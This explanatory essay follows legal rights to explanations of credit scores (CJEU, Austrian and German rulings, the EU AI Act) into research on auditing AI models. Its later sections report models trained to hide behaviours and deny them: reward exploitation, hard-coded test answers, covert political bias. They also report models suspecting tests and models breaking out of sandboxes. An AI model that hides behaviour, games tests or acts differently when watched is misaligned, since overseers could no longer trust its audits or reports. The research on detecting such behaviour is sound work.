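The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet told CK nothing more. She asked the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to make the company comply. The city refused, saying the company had already done enough. She then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out what the company still had to tell her.

By then there was also reason to doubt what she had been told. Dun & Bradstreet's score indicated that her credit was very good, yet the operator had considered her unable to pay €10 a month.

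Even a true statement about equal weighting can explain very little. Suppose, in an invented example, that an agency gives a customer's age, sex and address a value from 0 to 10 each and takes the average:

score = (age value + sex value + address value) / 3

With values of 8, 9 and 1 and three equal weights, the score is 6. The address's value of 1 lowered the score, but a customer who knows only the weights cannot see that.

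The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum information that would have filled this gap. It included CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value, such as an age band. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. But those scores would include other people's data, and the company claimed a trade secret. In February 2022 the Vienna court therefore asked the Court of Justice how much information CK had to receive, whether it had to be enough for her to contest the decision and check the explanation, and what should happen when providing it would expose secrets or other people's data.

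### What the company has to explain

The Court held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The judges began with the word "meaningful", which is closer to "useful" in the Dutch version of the GDPR and "relevant" in the Romanian one, and treated these meanings as complementary. They then considered the purpose of the right. People cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so the judges concluded that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation".

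A company does not satisfy this right by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself, although it would have given CK far more information than she had. A complete and accurate formula with hundreds of factors may still not show its reader why she was refused. The Court added that a company must explain its calculation even if it is complicated.

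The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how much different data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. In the invented example, an address value of 5 would have produced a score of 7.3. If the phone company required a 7, the customer would know that it refused her because of her address. But the agency may not know what score the phone company requires, so she might need answers from both.

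The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested a counterfactual explanation but did not require one. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that such information "could in particular be appropriate". An agency that gives a counterfactual can choose which change to describe, and lenders with quite different aims can give the same truthful counterfactual.

The Court dealt separately with CK's contradictory score. If Dun & Bradstreet had not shown her the credit profile that it sent to the operator, she was entitled to see it as part of her personal data. If that profile differed from the result she had been given, the company had to explain the difference. The law requires what is called a faithful explanation in AI, because the Court asked for an account of what the company "actually applied". Explaining a score that nobody used would not be enough.

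It is less clear how CK could tell whether the explanation was true, since she could still receive one that was intelligible and plausible but false. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be enough for her to establish that the decision was really based on it. The judges pointed out that she could check her own data under another part of Article 15, but they did not adopt the expert's proposal to give her a year of other scores for comparison.

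### The court as a confidential reader

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must hand the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that this rule could not apply, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

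The judgment thus gives CK's explanation a second audience, the data protection authority, which can study the formula and other customers' scores in confidence. Its staff have a legal duty of secrecy, so a company can show them its method without revealing it to competitors. They may also have the expertise that most customers lack, or can hire people who do.

However, the ruling requires the authority or court only to determine how much access the customer should get, although the Vienna court had also asked whether they should verify that the company's explanation was accurate. An official who noticed that a formula was unfair to thousands of people could investigate, because the GDPR gives authorities wide powers to demand information. But CK's right to an explanation does not oblige anyone to look for such a fault.

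The second reader also needs the company to cooperate. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports a separate case that the Federal Administrative Court decided in May 2025. A credit agency had claimed trade secrets but never submitted the material, despite the court's repeated requests. It had also denied holding any specific scores for the complainant, but the proceedings showed that it had sent clients scores that meant "very good creditworthiness". The court rejected the secrecy claim and gave the agency four weeks to provide an explanation, more than six years after the original complaint.

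### How courts and authorities have applied the ruling

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers. It warned that a general description of credit scoring would probably no longer be enough, that an answer had to address the individual's own case, and that companies could be fined for inadequate answers.

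A German regional court went into more detail in LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). A woman had applied to a series of banks for consumer loans, typically of €2,500 or €3,000, and received only refusals, mostly without reasons. The court ordered the credit agency to tell her which scores it had sent out on 19 occasions and which of her data it had used. For each item of data, the agency also had to state what the score would have been without it:

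effect of an item = score with all items − score without that item

The judges foresaw that this method could fail if, for example, her file contained two unpaid bills and either one was enough to lower the score. Removing only one bill would change nothing, so each would appear harmless. The court therefore told the agency to group similar items in such cases and report what the score would be without the whole group.

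Unlike Shapley values, these effects need not add up to the total difference from the average. The applicant in the earlier example had a 50% risk of default, which would have been 30% without the low income and 20% without the debt. The two effects add up to 50 points, but the risk was only 40 points above average. This hardly matters to someone contesting a refusal. If she thinks a debt on her file is not hers, she wants to know what the score would have been without it.

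The court also awarded her €3,000 in damages. It found that the agency let people correct or delete individual entries but had no procedure for contesting the score, so even a clear explanation would not have given her a way to challenge the calculation.

Other courts have made it harder to obtain an explanation. In *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), the OLG Bamberg, a German appeal court, announced that it intended to reject a claim against a credit agency. The claimant only vaguely suspected that a score had kept them from getting a tenancy, and the court noted that a landlord might have had a higher offer. It held that the agency did not have to help prove what a third party had based its decision on. The Bayreuth court had been more generous. Its claimant had to name the loans that banks had refused her, but the court presumed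 that a bank that pays for a score relies on it, unless the agency shows otherwise.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also requires a specific decision about the person. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and he asked the credit agency for information in 2021. A lower court ruled in his favour because a poor score could automatically prevent a customer from paying by instalments or on invoice. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that anyone had made such a decision about him.

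Under this condition, agencies do not have to explain scores that affected nobody. But a customer may have to show that a score decided her case before she can learn how it was calculated, which is hard if she was given no reasons for the refusal.

The condition is easier to meet when the refusal is obviously automatic. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, an Austrian energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, reconstructed the process and found that no human had been involved. It ruled that the credit agency KSV1870 had violated the man's right not to be subject to a fully automated decision and his right to information about it (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). noyb (2025), the privacy organisation that represented him, reports that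 both companies must give him an intelligible explanation and that KSV1870 may no longer score him automatically without his consent. The ruling was not yet final.

### One decision and the scoring system

An explanation of the kind the Court requires can help someone in CK's position by showing her a specific problem to contest, such as the agency confusing her with someone else, using an old address or sending the operator a different score from the one it showed her. The best sign that it had helped her would be a corrected score or a contract. Customers who have won since 2025 have been promised explanations. The Bayreuth claimant also received damages, and KSV1870 was banned from scoring the man automatically without his consent. None of these rulings shows whether an explanation led to a corrected score or a contract.

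Even with a perfect explanation of why she was refused, CK would not know how often the score is wrong, whether people in her district get worse scores than others who pay their bills equally reliably, or what the agency designed the score to predict. The Bayreuth claimant asked the court to declare the agency's automated scoring unlawful in general. The court refused because it could judge only a particular score that had reached a particular client. It remarked that the agency could otherwise calculate scores as it pleased.

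Combining the results of many individual requests may reveal patterns that no customer could find in her own file. In *CRIF case shows*, noyb describes collecting more than 28,000 scores from 2,400 people whom the Austrian agency CRIF had rated. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* reports that women averaged 547 points and men 522, and that the score rose by about 2.6 points with each year of age. At that rate, a 60-year-old would score 78 points more than a 30-year-old, a gap about three times as large as the one between women and men. People in Vienna averaged 523 points, compared with 530 for people outside Austria's largest cities.

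The patterns do not yet prove a fault. The participants joined a campaign, so they may not be typical of the people CRIF scores, and older people may on average be more reliable payers. noyb's account is also inconsistent, since its text describes age as the greatest influence, while its founder, Max Schrems, says in the same article that address matters most and age has little effect. Scores could differ greatly between districts even if the averages for whole cities are close, but separating the effects of age and address would require a proper statistical analysis.

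noyb has been working on one with a professor of financial mathematics, comparing the scores with participants' actual finances. Its interim view is that, for the 90% of people who always pay their bills, the score rests essentially on age, sex and address and is not a reliable measure of risk. CRIF told its business customers that neither the authority nor the courts had ever objected to its scoring procedure.

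In June 2026 noyb applied for an injunction against CRIF, and it is preparing a class action. noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Austria's Supreme Court has since ruled, in separate cases, that CRIF broke the GDPR by collecting data from address publishers. Those rulings concern where the data came from, so the judges didn't have to decide whether the scores predict anything. To test whether they do, noyb needed many people's scores and a record of how those people had managed their money, neither of which is in an explanation of one refusal.

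## Regulators and the evidence they are given

An authority can demand information about a whole AI system and compare many cases, while a customer who has been refused can ask about her own. The European Union's AI Act sets out different information for authorities, organisations that use AI systems, and people affected by the results.

The Act has one set of rules for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as credit scoring or recruitment, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Annex III lists the purposes, and Annex I lists the product laws. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Companies that develop the most capable ones have extra duties because these models pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm.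 The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops a system or model and "deployer" for an organisation that uses a system in its work, such as a hospital that buys diagnostic software.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products. The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. The European Commission's online editions of *Article 13*, *Article 86* and *Article 92* include the amended wording.

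| Reader | Provision | What the reader receives | Kind of evidence | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional users (deployers) | Article 13 | Instructions covering purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight and, where applicable, how to interpret outputs | Document | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Affected people | Article 86 | On request, the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Explanation | August 2026 on paper |
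| National authorities, and the bodies that assess products before sale | Article 11 and Annex IV | A technical file on design, data, testing and what the system is designed to optimise for | Document | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models | Article 53 and Annex XI | On request, a file on a model's training, design choices, evaluation and what it is designed to optimise for | Document | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
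| The Commission | Article 92 | Use of the model itself, through an interface or other technical means, including source code | Direct access | August 2026 |

Most of the evidence regulators receive is documentation about a system. Only affected people have a right to an explanation of a decision, and only the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to run its own tests. None of the five provisions requires a provider to explain a model's internal activity.

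### Instructions for users and files for authorities

The instructions under Article 13 resemble the sheet of "model facts" that Abgrall and colleagues suggested for doctors. If a provider knew that its model gave every patient with obesity a high score for heart failure, it would have to warn the hospital. But the duty covers only known and foreseeable risks, so the instructions would leave out a fault that nobody had found or could have expected. The instructions go to the hospital, which then has to pass the warning on to its doctors.

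Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. It does not prescribe feature attribution or any other method. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

Authorities receive much more. Annex IV requires a technical file to state the training target, or "what the system is designed to optimise for", and Annex XI has almost the same words for general-purpose models. In the example of the two lenders, neither applicant's explanation contained the target. Under Annex IV, lender B would have to state that it was looking for people who pay late, or mislead an authority. A lender that had arrived at the same formula by accident would truthfully state that its model was designed to predict repayment. An examiner who had seen missed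 payments raise the score could then tell that the formula did not fit that purpose.

Neither annex requires a statement of the learned objective, and a developer could not reliably supply one. An accurate technical file for the CoinRun agent would record that training had rewarded it for reaching the coin. An authority that relied on that file would wrongly expect the agent to look for the coin on a new level.

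The European Union also changed its rules to let small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, use a simplified form instead of writing a full file. Authorities that protect fundamental rights must now request a system's documents from the market surveillance authority, which supervises products on sale. They can still ask a company directly where other laws give them that power.

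### What the delay does to the right to an explanation

Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the data protection rules that the Austrian phone customer relied on, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help someone who was refused a loan by an officer who had read a score first. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

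The deployer has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender might say that the score counted heavily and that the applicant's income was too low, without describing how the model produced the score. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues for more in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), saying the information must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Article 86 does require explanations to be "meaningful", and judges in the Austrian case read that word generously.

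The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 itself. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, gives later dates to parts of Chapter III and to some new bans in Chapter II, but not to Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Article 86 has therefore applied on paper since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave before the amendment. But the right to an explanation depends on the system being high-risk, and the classification rules in Chapter III do not apply until December 2027. An applicant refused credit in October 2026 could argue that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and the lender could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The timetable does not settle the question.

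Even a willing lender might struggle to answer, because its supplier does not yet have to provide the instructions that Article 13 requires.

Some applicants may have to wait much longer for an explanation. Under Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new start date only if the system's design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, a bank could keep using an old scoring system without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, even after December 2027. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

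### The first requests to model developers

The Commission used its new powers over general-purpose models within a month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, its AI Office sent two sets of requests for information. One covered model safety and security, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance.

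Mondaq dates the AI Office's first requests for information to 29 August 2026, but Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He adds that companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions.

Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, although their title, "Simple request for information", makes them sound optional. It says that, for general-purpose models, Article 91 lets the Commission require documents and any further information needed to show compliance. Mondaq also describes a kind of simple request that a company may ignore, though it risks a fine if it replies with incorrect or misleading information, but that kind concerns AI systems.

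The requests came after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes them as a step that may come before a formal investigation; they were not accusations. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission has not named the companies, but Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that they included Chinese companies and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

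The companies reply with documents, so they decide how to describe their tests. A voluntary code of practice gives them a common way to do it. Arab48 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code, and that its chapter on safety and security is for the most advanced models. Signing helps a company show that it meets the Act's requirements but does not exempt it from them.

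### When the Commission can test a model itself

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on companies to offer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered to let the Commission use its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model but had not yet discussed access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model.

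Under Article 92, the AI Office can now evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting a board of member states. It may do so when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission's request for access must state its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

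Evaluators can use this kind of access to expose a false or careless document. If a company reports that its model refused nearly all of a set of dangerous requests, an evaluator can send similar requests through an ordinary programming interface and count the refusals.

It is less clear whether the Commission can examine a model's internals. Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, and source code does not show what the model learned in training. The phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" could cover weights and internal activity. The Commission still has to set the detailed conditions for evaluations in separate rules.

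If an evaluation went badly, the Commission could do more than fine the company. In extreme cases it could restrict, withdraw or recall models, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company facing a recall would have a strong reason to challenge the evidence, so the evaluators would need findings that another expert could check.

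### Six hundred audit reports by a language model

Someone with access to a model's internals still has to turn their findings into a report that others can check. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested this step with a language model as the auditor. The model had to read a passage from a law or other policy document, identify the issues the passage raised, and support each finding with quotations and evidence.

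Yoo used 60 passages from 11 documents, including the AI Act. The auditor was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, and it wrote one report on each passage under each of ten conditions, which makes 600 reports. Only the evidence changed:

report = *f*(passage, instructions, auditor, evidence)

In one condition the auditor had only the passage. In another it also had "surface" evidence, which a program produced by picking out the sentences with the most words such as "risk", "compliance" or "provider". For internal evidence, Yoo ran each passage through a second small model, Gemma 2 2B, and recorded its internal activity with four tools:

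- A sparse autoencoder supplied labelled features, such as "transparency".
- A "logit lens" translated the model's half-finished processing into the words it was leaning towards.
- Steering records showed how the output changed when Yoo pushed the internal activity in a chosen direction.
- Short descriptions in ordinary language, which Yoo derived from the autoencoder's results, suggested what the activity might mean.

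Depending on the condition, the auditor received the output of one tool, the output of all four, or a hybrid package that added surface evidence to all four. Another condition used the autoencoder's raw labels. The last was a shuffled control, in which the auditor received internal evidence from all four tools for a different passage and was not told of the mismatch.

To check the results, five reviewers wrote model answers before seeing any reports, then scored 240 reports from the four main conditions on a 1-to-5 scale. Grounding measures whether the main claims rest on specific words in the passage. For misuse, a lower score is better.

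| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal, all four tools | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled internal | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal evidence made almost no difference to correctness. Compared with surface evidence, it gave a better score for 8 passages, a worse one for 13 and the same for 39, a difference that could easily be chance. The auditor still reached roughly the right conclusions but supported them less well, with grounding worse for 53 of the 60 passages and better for none.

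The gap in misuse is partly due to how it was scored. Reviewers checked whether reports read too much into internal evidence, cited it too often or relied on irrelevant parts of it. A report written from surface evidence had no internal evidence to misuse, so a score of 1.00 is unsurprising. The fall in grounding is a better sign that something went wrong.

The auditor's choice of evidence helps explain the fall. With all four tools, it cited an average of 10.13 items per report, up from 3.87 with surface evidence. It cited 93.2% of the autoencoder features it received, which came with readable labels that sounded relevant to a policy document. It cited only 3.1% of the steering records, even though these at least showed that changing the activity changed the output.

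Yoo also checked what Gemma's internal activity contributed to its answers. In small tests, Gemma had to decide whether a text imposed an obligation, or who had authority under it. Yoo copied internal activity from a run on an intact text into a run on an altered one and measured how much of the preference for the right answer came back. For obligations, copying had an effect at two of the model's layers, but only at the last word-piece of the prompt, and the effect disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt. For authority, no effect was large enough to count. These results support a narrow claim about how the model produced an answer, but the reports cited broad labels such as "accountability" as if they were findings about the law.

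### Evidence from the wrong case

The shuffled control shows that the auditor did little to check its evidence. The auditor cited 9.65 items per report, almost as many as with the right evidence, and 95.9% of the autoencoder features, although all of them came from another passage. In 39 of the 60 reports, reviewers gave scores of at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. Those reports were largely right about the passage, which the auditor could still read, but they cited unrelated evidence. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak.

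One passage, from Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, required officials to keep information confidential and gave people a way to complain. With shuffled evidence, the auditor got much of this right but cited material about transparency from another case. An official who checked only whether the conclusion was sensible would have approved the report.

The wrong evidence also did some harm to the conclusions, which were less correct than with surface evidence for 54 of the 60 passages. In a passage on exceptions to the AI Act's high-risk category, the auditor missed part of the rule that systems which profile people always count as high-risk.

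The hybrid package had the highest scores for correctness and usefulness, perhaps because the selected sentences kept the auditor's attention on the text. But it also contained the most evidence, about 23 items on average compared with 3 for surface evidence, and Yoo did not test separately whether the selected sentences or the amount of evidence explained the scores. For every passage, misuse was still higher with the hybrid package than with surface evidence alone.

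This is one workshop paper with one author. Both models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and a stronger auditor might have noticed that the evidence did not match the passage. No human auditors took part, so the experiment cannot show whether officials would make the same mistake. Yoo measured agreement between reviewers on only 20 of the 60 passages and did not measure the accuracy of the autoencoder's labels, so the tools may have caused some of the auditor's mistakes.

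### Access for people who can test it

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need access to the inside of models because queries can miss hidden flaws. Yoo accepts that argument and asks what happens once auditors have that access. The results do not count against access itself, because internal evidence was of very little use in the experiment. The correct answer was always in the passage and depended on what a law says, not on anything inside Gemma, so a good auditor could have ignored the internal evidence.

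If the Commission audits a chatbot for a hidden trigger, no text contains the answer. Internal evidence might then be the only lead, as Casper and colleagues argue. Officials would also find it harder to notice that the evidence was irrelevant. Yoo's reviewers could compare each report with the passage, but officials would have nothing similar to check a report on hidden triggers against.

Much of what Casper and colleagues want to do with deeper access does not require readable labels. An auditor with the weights can train a copy of the model further to check whether it still has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. They can also use the weights to search for inputs that break its safeguards. Both methods can reveal behaviour that another expert can reproduce, such as a harmful answer to a particular prompt. An auditor who finds nothing has weaker evidence, because a different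 search might have succeeded.

An internal feature labelled "deception" is much weaker evidence by itself. It becomes more useful if the auditor changes the feature's activity and the model's behaviour changes as predicted, as happened when Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas with California. An authority that receives only the label in a report cannot run that test, and Yoo's results are a reason not to be impressed by a large number of such labels.

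The documents that the AI Act requires can help evaluators make better use of their access to a model. A training target in a technical file gives an evaluator a claim to test, and a list of the company's own tests shows which situations the company did not try. The evaluator can then create those situations, as researchers did when they moved the coin. The AI Act gives authorities a firmer right to these documents than to the model's weights.

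Authorities could also use Yoo's control before relying on a report. They would have the same auditor write the report again using internal evidence from a different model, without telling the auditor about the switch. If the conclusions and the auditor's confidence stayed the same, the internal evidence had not supported them. This would be quick when the auditor is a language model. Human experts would take longer, and the authority would need a second set who had not seen the original evidence.

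## Auditors searching for behaviour a model conceals

An authority can learn from a technical file what a developer rewarded in training, but someone has to examine the model itself to find out what it learned from that training. An auditor may be able to query the model freely and inspect its weights, which is far more access than a doctor or a loan applicant has, but the auditor also has a harder question to answer.

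An auditor cannot reliably find out whether a model is concealing a behaviour by asking it, because the model's account of itself may be false. Claude gave the wrong method when it explained how it had added 36 and 59, although nobody had trained it to mislead. A model with a concealed behaviour may deny that behaviour whenever someone asks.

The auditor also doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations could confirm a fault an engineer already suspected but were much less help in finding an unknown one. Their X-ray classifiers each did a single job, whereas a language model might flatter its users, invent sources or write faulty code, and nobody has a complete list of the ways it could go wrong.

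Auditors want to know how a model will behave in situations that have not yet come up. A model that behaves well only when it appears to be under test would pass an audit and misbehave later. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

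### Games with a known answer

An auditor who finds nothing may not have searched well enough, so researchers use auditing games to measure how well a search works. One team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and another team, which isn't told what the flaw is, tries to identify it. The first team can then check the answer.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 auditing game in which three of four human teams found the hidden objective of a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward. But people can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for reliable statistics.

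Anthropic therefore gave the same game to AI agents in July 2025. Its investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools to inspect its internals. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that searching the training data and inspecting the internals were both key to winning. However, it had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may succeed less often with other models, and one game cannot show which tools work in general.

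### An AI investigator and 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of games. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to each show one of 14 behaviours. Some of these, such as constant flattery, appear in many answers, and others appear only in particular contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

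The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, one more effective than the other. They trained one model for each of the 14 behaviours under each of the four combinations of methods, giving 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for every combination of tested model and tool.

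The black-box tools change how the investigator prompts the model. One has the model continue a piece of text outside the usual chat format, another has it write what the user might say next, and a third lets the investigator choose the opening words of the model's reply. Each tool also has an automated version, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and the investigator receives all the results together.

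| What the investigator had besides chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text continuation, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, automated | 53.2% |
| Choosing the opening of the reply, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automation | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a general testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

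Steering towards honesty is a white-box tool that alters the model's internal activity while it answers. The other white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. On the models with weaker training against confession, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents, but changed it by less than a point when they had used conversations. On the models with stronger training, white-box tools did three to four points worse than chat alone.

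The black-box tools also worked much better on some models than on others. Automated text continuation found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents, perhaps because these models readily produce similar documents. The hardest models to audit had learned the behaviour from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

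These percentages are a generous measure of auditing, because a run counted as a success if one guess in ten was right. A real auditor who reported ten hidden behaviours, nine of which didn't exist, would be of little use to a regulator. Every model in the set also had a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

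### Evidence the investigator did not use

Inspecting the internals sometimes made a large difference. One model criticised proposals to regulate AI when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder helped because it listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. But two of the automated black-box tools did better, with 15 successes each.

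More often, a tool produced useful evidence and the investigator still failed, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. This was partly because the investigator left tools unused. It never used plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. On behaviours that automated text continuation revealed reliably, the investigator succeeded in only about 15% of runs with the plain version.

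Tools could also mislead the investigator. After reading Petri's summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions, and in half of those runs it used them to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. It became better at recognising a model that deferred to users even when the users were wrong, identifying it in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it identified the model with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often claimed faults they did not have.

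The investigator did not always reach the right idea, even with relevant evidence. One model, when given impossible programming problems, hard-coded the expected test answers and presented the code as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

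A better investigator might use the same tools more effectively, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. People might also use the tools differently from agents. Anthropic cautions that its agents sometimes failed in ways a human would not, such as losing track during a long investigation, so experiments with agents are uncertain evidence about what would help human auditors.

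### A hidden rule for buying cars

The investigator got a hint of the model's hostility to AI regulation from the autoencoder, then confirmed its suspicion by talking to the model. A different prompt might have revealed the hostility just as well without the autoencoder. To find out what internal evidence adds, researchers have to control how much an auditor could learn without it.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, did this with 720 small models based on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Each had learned its own hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request broke a safety policy. Every case had ten labelled fields, such as a car's price and colour, and each rule used one to four of them. A third of the models had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third to give a confident but false explanation based on fields the rule did not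 use, and a third to decide without explaining.

One of the car models had a very simple rule:

condition = used → yes

The test included a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, eight seats and a price of $37,259, and the model answered yes. That answer would fit many rules, such as buying every BMW, every white car or every car under $50,000. An auditor who could choose the next question could ask about the same car in new condition and see the answer change to no. In this test, the auditor instead received ten decisions about randomly chosen cars, which is usually enough for a rule this simple. A false rule based on colour would match all ten by chance only about once in a thousand attempts.

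A truthful model would add "because condition = Used" to its answer, while a misleading one might say it chose the BMW because it was white. The model in this example had not learned to give explanations, and it added nothing when prompted with "yes, because".

The tools produced very different evidence about the BMW. Relevance patching, a form of feature attribution, gave condition the highest score, at 7.85, followed by price at 6.82 and year at 4.80. Colour scored lowest, at 0.91. Condition's lead over price was small, but the auditor received scores for all ten cars and could see which field consistently ranked highest. The logit lens showed that the model favoured "yes" from about the middle of its processing, but not why. The strongest features from a sparse autoencoder included some labelled "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions" and "references to legal or structured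 standards". When the researchers kept only the features about cars, a few mentioned condition, but they were mixed with others about BMWs, car safety and model years.

Relevance patching is a refinement of a simpler method based on gradients, which measures how sensitive the decision is to each part of the input:

field score = sum of ‖∂Δ / ∂*e*ₜ‖ over the words *t* in the field

Δ is the model's internal score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and *e*ₜ is the list of numbers that represents word *t* inside the model. The word "used" gets a high score if a small change to its numbers would change Δ a lot.

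### The most that internal evidence can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such tool could contribute. Let *D* be the decisions the auditor has seen, *V* the model's own explanation and *W* the output of an internal tool. *X* is a new case, and *Y* is the model's decision on it. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible prediction of *Y* from *X* and whatever stands in the brackets. Then:

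0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*,*V*,*W*) − Acc\*(*D*,*V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*;*W* | *D*,*V*,*X*))

The expression in the middle is the improvement from adding the internal tool. It can't be negative, because a predictor given *W* doesn't have to use it. On the right, *I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much *W* reveals about the decision to someone who already knows the earlier decisions, the explanation and the new case. If *W* reveals nothing further, *I* is zero and the tool cannot improve the prediction.

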